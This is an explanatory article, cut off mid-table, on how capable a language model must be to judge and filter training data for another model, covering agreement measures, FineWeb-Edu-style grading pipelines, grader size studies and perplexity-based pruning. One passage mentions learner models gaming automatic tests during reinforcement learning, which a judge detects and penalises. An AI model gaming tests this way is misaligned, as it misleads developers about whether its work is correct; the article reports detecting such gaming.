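# How Capable a Model Must Be to Judge Training Data

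## What judging training data means and how reliability is measured

A large language model learns almost everything it can do from text. Developers can collect far more text than they want to train on, and much of it is spam, boilerplate or errors, so they have to choose what to keep. No group of people could read it all, so developers now use other language models to do much of the selection.

A judge is any model whose output decides which data another model, the learner, trains on, or how much weight those data get. The practical question is how capable the judge has to be, and in particular what happens when it is weaker than the learner. Data quality here means how much the data improve the learner on the tasks the developer cares about, which can differ from how good the data look to a reader. For example, a forum thread full of typos may help a model learn more about debugging than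 a polished press release would.

### Where judges come in

Training usually runs in stages. In pretraining, the learner predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. A number called the loss measures how bad the predictions are, and training adjusts the learner's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, to reduce it. Fine-tuning continues in the same way on a much smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the learner writes its own responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score can come from a program that runs tests or from a judge.

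Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes judges at nearly every stage of developing Beam, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download. The developers started from 245 billion web pages. For the English web text, a strong language model labelled several hundred thousand documents as worth keeping or not. The developers then trained a small classifier to imitate those labels, using little enough compute to run on all the remaining text. For synthetic data (text that models write for other models to learn from), they checked candidates using reference answers, code execution and model judges, then accepted, repaired or dropped them. The fine-tuning examples came from an earlier version of Beam and were also filtered for correctness and quality. During reinforcement learning on programming tasks, a judge inspected solutions that had already passed the automatic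 tests. If the judge flagged a solution as gaming the tests, the solution lost its credit for correctness.

The other common case is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same request and a label for the better one. Developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which then scores responses during reinforcement learning. The labels used to come mostly from people, but now they often come from a judge.

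Mistakes do more harm in some of these jobs than in others. One bad web page among billions has very little effect on the trained model. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained can drift towards the responses that a faulty judge overrates.

### Three senses of "reliable"

People call a judge reliable when it agrees with a trusted standard, when its verdicts stay the same under changes that shouldn't matter, or when training on the data it picked improves the learner. A judge can have one of these properties without the others.

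A judge that always prefers the first response looks perfectly reliable when it is asked the same question repeatedly, but its verdict reverses whenever the two responses are swapped. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found a milder version of this problem in Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. The model reproduced its own verdicts almost perfectly (0.992 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), but it had the worst order bias of the group, favouring one position about 69% of the time, where an unbiased judge would be at 50%.

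**Agreement.** The obvious measure is the share of items on which the judge and a human give the same label. It misleads when one label is much more common. If 80% of documents are bad, a judge that rejects everything agrees with the human 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each party uses each label. For the judge that rejects everything, both are 0.8 and kappa is zero.

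Percentage agreement and kappa can differ widely. On MT-Bench, a set of human-labelled comparisons between chatbot answers, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the humans 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.511. They attribute the difference to chance agreement, but that seems to explain at most part of it. Correcting for their own estimate of chance agreement, about one third, would lower 0.849 only to about 0.77. Their percentage excludes comparisons that humans called a tie. Kappa may include them, which would probably explain much of the remaining difference. The advice to report kappa is still sound.

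Which measure matters also depends on how the developer uses the grades. In *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), Gemma-3-27B was among the worst models at matching human annotators' grades on a 0-to-5 scale, but it did relatively well at putting documents in the right order. A filter that keeps the top tenth of a corpus uses only the order, so it is unaffected by a judge that is consistently too harsh or too generous. With a fixed cut-off such as "keep everything graded 3 or above", the same judge would cause the filter to keep too few or too many documents.

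The human labels used as the standard for judging models can themselves be inconsistent. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), graduate students and professors marked about 500 web documents as useful or not for training, and agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Much higher figures tend to come from easier material. *DataMan* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports over 95% agreement between GPT-4 and a human majority, but on only 20 documents, ten clearly good and ten clearly bad. That is a reasonable check that a prompt works at all, but a developer can learn very little from it about middling documents, which are the hard ones to judge.

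A less strict test is whether a judge could replace one human annotator. *AltRA-Test* (2026) replaces one person's labels with a model's and checks whether agreement within the panel stays as high as before. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Passing doesn't mean much where the human annotators hardly agree to begin with.

**Stability.** In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), Shaik, Villuri and Doboli had four small judges compare pairs of responses. Repeating 100 pairs in the same order changed no verdicts, but swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 of them, depending on the judge. Across the larger set of 534 pairs, the original verdict was right 60–69% of the time when it stayed the same after the swap and 47–51% when it changed, which is about chance. A verdict that depends on the order is therefore a sign that the judge had little basis for choosing. This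 fits with the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), which reports that order effects are strongest when the two responses are close in quality.

The wording of a prompt can also change a model's judgments. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that restructuring a prompt's clauses without changing its meaning moved annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings, though substituting synonyms made no significant difference. The style of the document can have a similar effect. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their content. For roughly 5–7% of the pages, three widely used quality classifiers rejected the original but accepted the rewrite. Some of those pages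 may really have improved, since the model won't have preserved the content exactly, but the rewriting was meant to change only the presentation.

**Improvement of the learner** is the property developers ultimately want, and the direct way to measure it is to train a model on the data. Reflection AI's document judge reached a kappa of 0.82 on a small set of hand-picked test documents. The team still used trial training runs as its main test because it thought agreement with people "does not necessarily predict" compute efficiency, meaning how much computation the data save in reaching a given loss. The classifiers that agreed best with the labels also produced the best training data. In *DataComp-LM*, however, a prompted 7-billion-parameter grader matched human labels better than simpler filters did but selected worse data.

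A judge could agree with humans and give consistent verdicts without measuring how much a model would learn from the data. Suppose a corpus contains ten thousand nearly identical explanations of photosynthesis, all clear and correct. A human would mark each one as good, the judge would agree every time, and reordering or rewording would not change its verdicts. But a model trained on the corpus would learn almost nothing from the last nine thousand explanations.

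Whether filtering improves a model also depends on what the developer wants the model to do well. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, trained small models on web text that a classifier had selected for its resemblance to a trusted high-quality collection. Stricter filtering generally raised the models' scores on school science questions, but for most of the collections they tried, very strict filtering made the models worse at predicting the trusted collection itself. The same grades may also be more useful for training one model than another.

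### Precision, recall and the share of good data

For filtering, where the judge's score decides which data to keep, three quantities are more useful than a single accuracy figure. Precision is the share of the kept data that is good. Recall is the share of the good data that the filter keeps. The selection ratio is the share of all the data that it keeps.

Take 1,000 documents, of which 200 are good. A judge keeps 80% of the good ones and mistakenly keeps 20% of the bad ones. That gives 160 good documents and, since 20% of 800 is also 160, 160 bad ones. Recall is 80%, the selection ratio is 32%, and precision is only 50%: half of what the learner trains on is still bad. The judge labelled 800 of the 1,000 documents correctly, which is exactly as many as the judge that rejects everything. (Kappa does tell them apart, at about 0.49 against zero.)

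The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of good documents in the pool before filtering. In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the fraction of bad documents that slip through, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}.$$

The same judge, with the same 80% and 20%, does very differently on three pools of 1,000 documents:

| Good documents in the pool | Good kept | Bad kept | Precision |
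|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 200 | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 20 | 16 | 196 | 8% |

Reaching 90% precision on the middle pool without losing any more good documents would require a much better judge, one that lets through only about 2% of the bad documents instead of 20%. The alternative is to raise the score a document needs to be kept, which usually increases precision but lowers recall, leaving less data to train on.

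High precision alone doesn't make a filter useful. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a filter that keeps one good document and discards everything else, which has perfect precision but is useless. The paper requires the kept data to be clearly better than the original pool and the discarded data to be clearly worse. A judge meets both requirements if, for example, good documents make up 20% of the pool, 50% of what it keeps and about 6% of what it discards. Such a judge is helpful, but half of what it keeps is still bad.

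Base rates matter just as much when the job is to catch something rare. When Reflection AI converted scanned pages to text, the conversion model sometimes got stuck and repeated itself, so the team built a detector for those faulty pages. Its precision, here the share of flagged pages that really were faulty, was 89.5%. Its recall was 92.0%, and it wrongly flagged only 0.06% of clean pages. These figures imply that about one page in 200 was faulty. If the detector had flagged 20% of clean pages, like the judge in the example, only about one flagged page in 40 would have been faulty.

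Rarity also makes measurement difficult, because a random sample of 1,000 such pages would contain perhaps five faulty ones, far too few to estimate recall. Reflection AI therefore sampled suspicious pages more heavily, then weighted each page in inverse proportion to its chance of selection so that the final figures still described the whole corpus.

### Why parameter count is a poor measure of capability

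Parameter count is a reasonable measure of how capable a judge must be when comparing models from the same family and year, but not when comparing models across families and years.

Parameter count is an imperfect measure of capability, partly because it isn't always clear which count to use. Beam, a mixture-of-experts model, has 501.3 billion parameters but activates only 23.4 billion of them for any given token. More importantly, training methods and data improve, so newer models can do more with the same number of parameters. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's effective size as the number of parameters a fixed reference model would need to match its performance, and its capability density as effective size divided by actual size. Among open models released since 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. If that held for a year, a model could match one about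 twelve times its size from the year before. The exact rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference model, so the upward trend is more reliable than the specific figure.

A larger model is not always a more reliable judge. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the objectively correct answer, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.289 for Qwen 3 8B (April 2025) and 0.283 for Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024), a model almost nine times as large. The larger model did better on their other two benchmarks, clearly so on one. A larger model can also be less consistent than a smaller one from the same family. In experiments by Shaik and colleagues, swapping the order of the responses changed Qwen3-4B's verdict on 31% of JudgeBench pairs and Qwen3-8B's on 37%.

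A judge probably needs more parameters to notice a false claim about an obscure subject than to notice bad writing. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) argues that facts take up room in a model's parameters however well it is trained, and finds that knowledge of obscure facts closely tracks total parameter count across 93 open-weight models.

The two usual alternatives to counting parameters are training compute and benchmark scores. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A common rule of thumb puts it at about six times the active parameters times the training tokens, or roughly 3 × 10²⁴ for Beam's pretraining. It reflects longer training but not better data or methods. Benchmark scores measure performance directly, provided the benchmark resembles the job. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels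 are human preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench.

Experiments on judges still mostly report parameter counts, because that is the number people know. The sizes quoted from here on apply only to the model family and year of each experiment. A task that needed a 70-billion-parameter judge in 2024 may need a much smaller one now.

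## Large models that grade documents and small classifiers that apply the grades

FineWeb, a public collection of cleaned web text, contains about 15 trillion tokens. Grading all of it with a 70-billion-parameter model would take around 2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (about two per parameter for each token read), or roughly two thirds of what Reflection AI used to pretrain Beam. Developers avoid most of that computation, as Reflection AI did, by using a small classifier that imitates a large model's grades, a technique usually called distillation.

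FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, is the example that most later work copies. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how its developers built it:

1. A large model graded a sample. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, from Meta, scored 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding up points for separate criteria. The prompt told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers.
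2. A small classifier learned the grades. An existing embedding model turned each page into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the team fitted a linear regression that predicts Llama's grade from those numbers. They used 410,000 of the pages for this and held back 50,000 to test it.
3. The classifier scored the whole corpus. This took 6,000 hours on H100 chips. Llama would probably have needed more than a million.
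4. The developers set a threshold. They kept pages that scored at least 3 after rounding, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

*GneissWeb* (2025) reports that lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, four times as many. The FineWeb-Edu team tried several thresholds and chose 3 because it best balanced results on knowledge and reasoning tests against results on other tests.

Training on the filtered dataset, FineWeb-Edu, instead of ordinary FineWeb raised a 1.71-billion-parameter model's score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

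This pipeline could fail if the grader is too weak to give good grades or if the classifier is too weak to reproduce them.

### How large the grader has to be

In *Large Language Model-guided Document Selection*, Kong, Gunter and Pang (2024) varied both the grader and the classifier. The experiment is unusually clean because they changed one thing at a time and trained a learner on each result. Their graders date from 2023, though, so the model sizes are now mostly of historical interest.

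The team, at Apple, started from 878 billion tokens of web text that had already been through other filters. The grader read the middle 1,500 tokens of each of two million documents and answered yes or no to whether the snippet was educational and engaging for a college student. A classifier learned the answers and scored the corpus. With their main grader, Llama-2-chat 70B, the team kept about the top quarter, which was roughly the share that the grader had approved. They then trained 1-billion-parameter learners, always on the same number of tokens. Smaller graders from the same family gave these results:

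| Llama-2-chat grader | Learner's average, seven tests | Learner's average, nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered data) | 58.10 | 48.63 |
| 7B | 57.44 | 48.13 |
| 7B with five worked examples | 58.55 | 48.80 |
| 13B | 59.50 | 50.39 |
| 70B | 61.14 | 51.41 |

The 13B and 70B graders helped, but the 7B grader approved about 98% of the documents, so it hardly distinguished between them. The model trained on its selections scored slightly below the one trained on unfiltered data, but that may well be noise. The paper reports nine-test averages of both 50.39 and 50.05 for what appears to be the same 13B grader with the same prompt, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

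As worked examples, the team put five documents with the 70B model's answers in the 7B model's prompt. This recovered 1.1 of the 3.7 points separating the 7B grader from the 70B one. The learner then did as well as it would have with no filtering, or perhaps slightly better, so a developer would have gained almost nothing by filtering this way.

Kong and colleagues also tried three wordings of the question. On the nine-test average, learners scored between 49.90 and 50.86 with the 13B grader and between 50.96 and 51.41 with the 70B grader. They conclude that larger graders are less sensitive to the prompt. This is plausible, but three prompts per grader is weak evidence when two apparently identical set-ups can differ by 0.34. The ranking of the two graders seems better supported, because learners scored slightly higher with the 70B grader's worst prompt than with the 13B grader's best.

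Almost all of the benefit at this scale was on science questions. Of the seven tests, the two ARC sets account for about 80% of the total gain from the 70B grader, and SciQ, another science set, brings the share to 96%. Scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense, fell slightly. One would expect this pattern from a filter that selects for educational value, and it means the 70B grader is better specifically at finding text that helps with exam questions. Kong and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter learners using the 70B grader, and the largest gain was again on an exam, MMLU, which rose from 29.98 to 35.51, while the nine-test average rose only from 58.72 to 59.93.

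### A grader that approves everything may still rank documents

The 7B grader may have failed because it couldn't tell good documents from bad ones, or because it could but set its standard so low that nearly every document passed. Its yes-or-no answers are not enough to determine which. The classifier produced a graded score, but it was trained on answers that were nearly all "yes", so it had little information for picking out the best quarter.

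Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, avoid this problem by using the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes" instead of its answer. If a model gives one document a 97% chance of "yes" and another 99%, it approves both, but the second ranks higher. Their method, Ask-LLM, keeps as many of the highest-ranked documents as the developer wants. They adopted it partly because asking models for numerical grades had given noisy results on borderline documents.

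They tested scorers from the Flan-T5 family, from about 60 million parameters to about 11 billion, as well as Gemma-7B. The models are old because the work first appeared in 2024. Each scorer read every document in C4, a cleaned web corpus of 184 billion tokens, instead of being distilled into a smaller classifier. Flan-T5 Base, with roughly 250 million parameters, usually selected better data than perplexity filtering did, regardless of the size of the model used to measure perplexity. Perplexity filtering keeps the text that a model finds easiest to predict. So a model far smaller than Llama-2-chat 7B could rank documents well enough to help, at least when the models being trained had 60 or 800 million parameters. This suggests that a tendency to say "yes", rather than an inability to judge quality, is a plausible part of the 7B grader's problem. Kong and colleagues could have checked this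 by keeping the quarter of documents with the highest "yes" probabilities, but they don't report trying it.

The advantage of larger scorers grew with the size of the learner. In the comparison of training speed, the smallest scorer was best for the 60-million-parameter learner, while Flan-T5 XL, with about 3 billion parameters, was best for the 800-million-parameter learner.

Sachdeva and colleagues also looked at the documents on which the smallest and largest Flan-T5 scorers disagreed most. These are the percentile ranks that each gave, where 100 is best:

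| Document | Smallest scorer | Largest scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a networking device for the Amiga computer | 1 | 98 |
| Article on giant lamps installed as public art in Manchester | 8 | 97 |
| Plumber's advertisement repeating the name of the town | 86 | 20 |
| Jumble of classified ads, from embalming powder to land | 91 | 3 |

They conclude that larger scorers recognise obscure but real information and reject advertising copy that small ones accept. Most of the examples support this, but they are hand-picked, and some don't fit. The largest scorer ranked a blurb praising the "charm" of a New Mexico housing subdivision at the 92nd percentile and dull but informative software release notes at the 9th.

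A broader comparison measured agreement on 500,000 documents with Kendall's tau, the share of document pairs that two scorers put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.42 between the two largest Flan-T5 models, so they agreed on about 71% of pairs. Gemma-7B agreed with each of them about equally well. Tau was −0.04 between the smallest and largest Flan-T5 models, which is no better than chance. The more capable scorers thus seem to have been converging, though 71% is still not very high. Yet scorers that disagreed this much could produce learners of similar quality. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest this is because a learner's performance depends on the training set as a whole, and many different selections of documents can be about equally good.

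Scoring every document directly takes a lot of computing, however. On C4, the 11-billion-parameter scorer used about twice as much computing time as training the 800-million-parameter learner did, and the 3-billion-parameter scorer used about 40% as much as that training. By a conservative estimate, the 3-billion-parameter scorer's selections let the learner reach the same quality with 44% less training, so scoring uses almost as much computing as it saves on a single training run. It is worthwhile only if developers reuse the scores or can replace the scorer with a model that needs less computing.

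### Newer graders compared with people

*Judging Quality Across Languages*, a more recent paper, compares graders of different sizes against human grades. Fifteen people used the FineWeb-Edu prompt as guidelines to grade 511 documents from 0 to 5, and three people graded each document. They were trained first because some annotators in a pilot had partly misunderstood the task despite having the written guidelines. The team then translated the documents into 35 European languages and had twelve open models grade them. The table shows the average Spearman correlation with the human grades, which is 1 if the model puts the documents in the same order as the people and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

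| Grader | Parameters | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 27B | 0.699 |
| Llama-3.3 | 70B | 0.684 |
| Gemma-2 | 9B | 0.682 |
| Mistral-3.1 | 24B | 0.680 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8B | 0.655 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 32B | 0.645 |
| Gemma-2 | 27B | 0.640 |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 0.630 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 72B | 0.626 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7B | 0.617 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 14B | 0.588 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3B | 0.462 |

Only Llama-3.2-3B is far behind. Among the other models, size has little relation to performance. Gemma-2 9B beats Gemma-2 27B, and Qwen-2.5 72B is barely ahead of Qwen-2.5 7B. The paper suggests that graders may need to exceed a certain number of parameters unless they have had special training for the task. That could be right, but Llama-3.2-3B was the only model tested with under 7 billion parameters, and it might simply be a poor grader for its size.

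These documents were probably also easier to rank than a random sample from the web. The team chose 100 documents at each grade Llama-3-70B had assigned for FineWeb-Edu, except the top grade, for which only 11 of roughly 450,000 were available. In a real crawl, most of the work is separating mediocre pages from slightly better ones.

Models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters ranked documents about as well as models several times larger, whereas Llama-2-chat 7B, from 2023, was nearly useless in the Apple experiment. The two tests can't be compared exactly, because one used yes-or-no answers and trained learners, while the other used rankings and human grades. Even so, the Apple results don't show that graders today need 13 billion parameters.

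### Setting a criterion and applying it

The classifier that applies the grades can be much smaller than the grader. Kong and colleagues trained classifiers of three sizes on the 70B grader's answers, then trained a 1-billion-parameter learner on the documents each classifier selected. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, measures how well each classifier reproduced the grader's answers on documents it hadn't seen. It is high only when precision and recall are both high.

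| Classifier | F1 | Learner's average, seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| 85M | 0.78 | 60.24 |
| 302M | 0.81 | 60.88 |
| 1B | 0.84 | 61.14 |

The 85-million-parameter classifier preserved about 70% of the gain over unfiltered data. With the 70B model's grades, it also scored higher than the pipeline that used the 13B model's grades (59.50), even though that pipeline apparently had the 1-billion-parameter classifier. A developer with a limited budget should therefore improve the grader before enlarging the classifier, especially since the grader reads only a sample.

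Newer work also uses small models to label documents. Essential AI's *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025) used a fine-tuned model with 0.5 billion parameters to label a 24-trillion-token corpus by topic, format, complexity and quality. The model's agreement with other annotators was within 3% of that of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model 64 times its size. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, the part of each classifier that was trained to grade is smaller still. It is a small network on top of a frozen embedding model and has less than 1% of the total parameters.

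Busa-Fekete and colleagues use clustering instead of a trained classifier to extend a large model's grades to similar text. They group similar chunks of text into a tree of clusters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash grades up to 100 chunks from a cluster. The method keeps the whole cluster if the average grade is clearly high and discards it if the average is clearly low. Otherwise, it repeats the process on the smaller clusters inside. Gemini graded fewer than 10% of the chunks, and models trained on the selected text performed 1–5% better than models trained on unfiltered data.

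Applying a criterion is easier because the classifier learns from examples instead of instructions. A prompted grader has to infer from a paragraph of English what "educational" covers, including the awkward cases. A classifier trained on 400,000 graded pages only has to find features that go with high grades. For educational value, many of these are probably on the surface, such as vocabulary, topic, layout, and whether the text explains anything. I expect this approach to fail for criteria without such surface signs, like whether a historical claim is true. The Apple and FineWeb-Edu work used prompts about educational value, with no instruction to check facts, so the results are weak evidence about how small a fact-checking classifier could be.

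*propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly what small models can learn from examples. The team fine-tuned models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to label documents on 18 properties, including reasoning depth, commercial bias and the presence of personal information. The laborious part was writing the definitions, which took about two weeks of repeated trial annotations and resulted in a rubric of roughly 8,000 words. Several frontier models then used the full rubric to label the training documents.

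The team measured each model's agreement with Gemini-3-Pro on 3,000 test documents, mostly using a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. The 4B model scored 0.779, ahead of Gemini-3-Flash and every open model tested, including much larger ones. The 0.6B model scored 0.729. The general-purpose models had the full rubric in their prompts. The fine-tuned models had learned the rubric in training, so they needed only a short list of properties and allowed values. When the team gave some of the general-purpose models the short prompt instead, they did worse.

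A good grader can't make up for a bad rubric, even one that sounds sensible. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs*, an account of building a training set from PDF files, compared four prompts using the same grader, Qwen3-235B, and the same kind of small classifier. The original FineWeb-Edu prompt, which rewards material for schoolchildren, selected surprisingly good data. Filtering with a revised version that gave the highest grades to expert-level analysis produced almost the same results as not filtering, and stricter cut-offs made them worse. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the original prompt's filter kept 6.5% of the data and the revised one's kept about 20%. Hugging Face also suggests that its tests may not have rewarded expert knowledge.

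Other comparisons suggest that changing the criterion mostly changes which tests improve. Busa-Fekete and colleagues found similar average gains with the FineWeb-Edu prompt and a general-purpose one. The FineWeb-Edu prompt raised MMLU scores more (a relative gain of 4.5% against 1.5%), while the general-purpose prompt raised HellaSwag scores more (3.8% against 2.4%). *SmolLM2* (2025) reports a similar split between FineWeb-Edu and the DCLM dataset, whose filter favours a more conversational style, and its developers chose a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM.

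People wrote the rubrics in all of these cases, but Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) had GPT-4o mini go through 20,000 FineWeb documents line by line and describe in its own words what seemed wrong with the bad lines. They grouped the descriptions into nine categories and trained a small classifier to recognise those categories. This is a good way to find kinds of junk that nobody thought to put in a rubric. It also requires more of the model, which has to notice problems without being told what to look for. The classifier won't learn to recognise any kind of problem the model misses.

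### When the answer key is another model's grades

Many of the accuracy figures for these pipelines measure agreement with another model. FineWeb-Edu's classifier has an F1 of 82%, with Llama-3-70B's grades treated as the correct answers. The F1 figures in the Apple study likewise measure agreement with Llama-2-chat 70B. Hugging Face chose Qwen3-235B to grade its PDFs partly because the model's grades were close to Claude Sonnet 4's. The reference grades for propella-1 came from Gemini-3-Pro.

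Suppose that documents are simply good or bad, that a reference model labels 75% of them correctly, and that a small classifier agrees with the reference 90% of the time. The classifier is right on 65% of documents if all its disagreements are new mistakes, and on 85% if they all correct the reference's mistakes. A second classifier that agrees with the reference only 85% of the time could be right on 60% to 90% of documents, so it might be more accurate than the first despite agreeing less often.

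Small classifiers can match human grades better than the large models that supplied their training grades. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, the classifiers reached an average correlation of about 0.74 with the human grades, compared with 0.68–0.70 for the three large models. The paper attributes part of this to the classifiers' continuous scores, which can distinguish documents that would receive the same whole-number grade. Averaging probably helps as well. If a large model gives similar pages sometimes a 2 and sometimes a 3, a classifier trained on many such pages will learn to predict about 2.5. An evaluation against the large models' grades would have counted these improvements as errors.

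Averaging removes only errors that vary from page to page. If the grader consistently gives too much credit to confident prose, the classifier will learn to do the same, and comparing it with a reference model that has the same bias won't reveal the error. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that high agreement could partly reflect shared biases, because their small models learned from frontier models and another frontier model graded the test. The comparison with larger general-purpose models also somewhat favors the small models, because only they had been trained to imitate labels of this kind. I think the result is good evidence that a 4B model can learn to apply a long rubric roughly as a frontier model would, but it isn't evidence that the labels are right. The team had also not yet tested whether filtering data with these labels improves a model trained on it.

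Human grades help with shared biases, but they don't show whether the criterion is good. The annotators in *Judging Quality Across Languages* followed the FineWeb-Edu prompt, so a model's agreement with them shows only that it can apply that prompt as trained people do.

Agreement between two judges is more useful once a developer has trained a learner on data that one of them selected. Sachdeva and colleagues found that when two judges' scores had a rank correlation above 0.8, the data they selected gave similar training results. A developer with a judge that works can therefore test a cheaper replacement by comparing the two judges' scores on a sample, without training another learner. If the correlation is low, the developer would have to train a learner to find out whether the replacement works, since judges that disagree can select equally good data.

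## Selecting examples by a small model's loss

A language model can also score data without a prompt or a rubric. Developers feed it a text, measure how badly it predicts each token, and use the average loss as the score. The model doesn't have to follow instructions or interpret a term like "educational", so it can be very small. In experiments from 2024, models with 124 to 350 million parameters selected useful data for training models up to 100 times their size. Newer tests support the method less clearly, and some suggest that no model is needed.

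### Perplexity pruning

Developers usually report the loss as perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

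Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, pruned two large corpora this way:

1. They split each corpus at random and trained a reference model with 125 million parameters on one part.
2. They computed the reference model's perplexity on every document in the other part.
3. They sorted those documents and kept one band: the lowest, the middle or the highest perplexities. In the main experiments the band was half of the documents.
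4. They trained learners with 1 and 3 billion parameters on that band.

The table shows the 1-billion-parameter learner's average on 33 question-answering tasks, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0.

| Documents kept | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Lowest perplexity | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Highest perplexity | 15.62 | 14.52 |

With the best band for each corpus, the 3-billion-parameter learner gained 2.04 points on the Pile and 0.59 on Dolma. It matched the learner trained on unpruned data with about 31% fewer training steps on the Pile and about 12% fewer on Dolma.

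Keeping the most predictable text was the worst choice on both corpora. Sachdeva and colleagues compared Ask-LLM with this version of perplexity filtering, so Ask-LLM may have looked better than it would have against a well-chosen perplexity band.

The best perplexity band probably differs between the two corpora because their contents differ. The Pile combines 22 sources, and only 16% of it is general web text. Much of the rest is code, scientific papers and legal documents, whose rigid formats tend to be easy to predict. Keeping the high-perplexity half nearly doubled the share of web text and cut the shares of biomedical papers and GitHub code to a third or less of their original values. Dolma is already 81% web text, and its perplexities are distributed symmetrically around a single peak. Its low-perplexity text is more likely to be boilerplate and its high-perplexity text garbage, with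 ordinary prose in the middle.

If that is right, some of the gain on the Pile came from changing the mixture of sources, not from finding the better documents within each source. The learner's results fit this, since its scores rose on general knowledge and language, but the 3-billion-parameter learner's score on symbolic problem solving fell from 4.88 to 2.91. Pruning each source separately would test this.

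You can't tell from the reference model's scores which band to keep, so Ankner and colleagues trained learners on each one, a method the next section covers. The best band for the 1-billion-parameter learner also helped the larger one, though.

Ankner and colleagues used only one size of reference model. *When Less is More* (2023) tried sizes from 124 million to 52 billion parameters and found that larger ones pruned better, but the improvement was small. The largest model's selections reduced the learner's perplexity by 2.2% compared with the best result from the smallest. The learner's perplexity may also be the wrong measure. When Ankner and colleagues pruned the Pile, their 1-billion-parameter learner got worse at predicting held-out text from the Pile (its perplexity rose from 7.83 to 8.51), even though its task scores improved.

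Training on five times as many tokens reduced the gain on Dolma from 1.51 points to 0.84 but hardly changed the gain on the Pile. A later section discusses *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which examines whether very large training runs need filtering at all.

### Instruction-following difficulty

With fine-tuning examples, a judge can measure how much the instruction helps it predict the answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, used a score called instruction-following difficulty, or IFD:

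$$\text{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

Here $x$ is the instruction and $y$ is the answer. A low score means the instruction makes the answer much easier to predict. A score of 1 or more means the instruction doesn't make the answer easier to predict, which suggests that the two don't match. The method discards those examples and keeps the highest-scoring of the rest. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects examples of the chip-design language Verilog, divides the losses instead of the perplexities but uses the same cut-off of 1.

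Suppose the instruction is to put "She walks to school" into the past tense. A small model's average loss on the answer might be 4.0 without the instruction and 0.5 with it. The perplexity then falls from 54.6 to 1.6, and the IFD is 0.03. If the instruction is to write a story about a dragon, the loss might fall only from 3.0 to 2.8, because there are countless possible stories. The perplexity falls from 20.1 to 16.4, the IFD is 0.82, and the method prefers the story. (Dividing the losses gives 0.125 and 0.93, so the order is the same here, though it won't always be.)

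*Superfiltering* used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to judge training data for Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On three instruction datasets, the rank correlation between GPT-2's IFD scores and those of Llama-2 7B was between 0.68 and 0.80. The two rankings matched less well at the very top. Only 24–42% of the examples in one model's top 5% were also in the other's, rising to 49–61% for the top 15%.

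Li and colleagues then trained Llama-2 7B on 5% of Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 compared each learner's responses with those of a learner trained on the whole dataset. A winning score above 1 means the learner trained on less data won more often than it lost.

| How they chose the 5% | Winning score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.936 |
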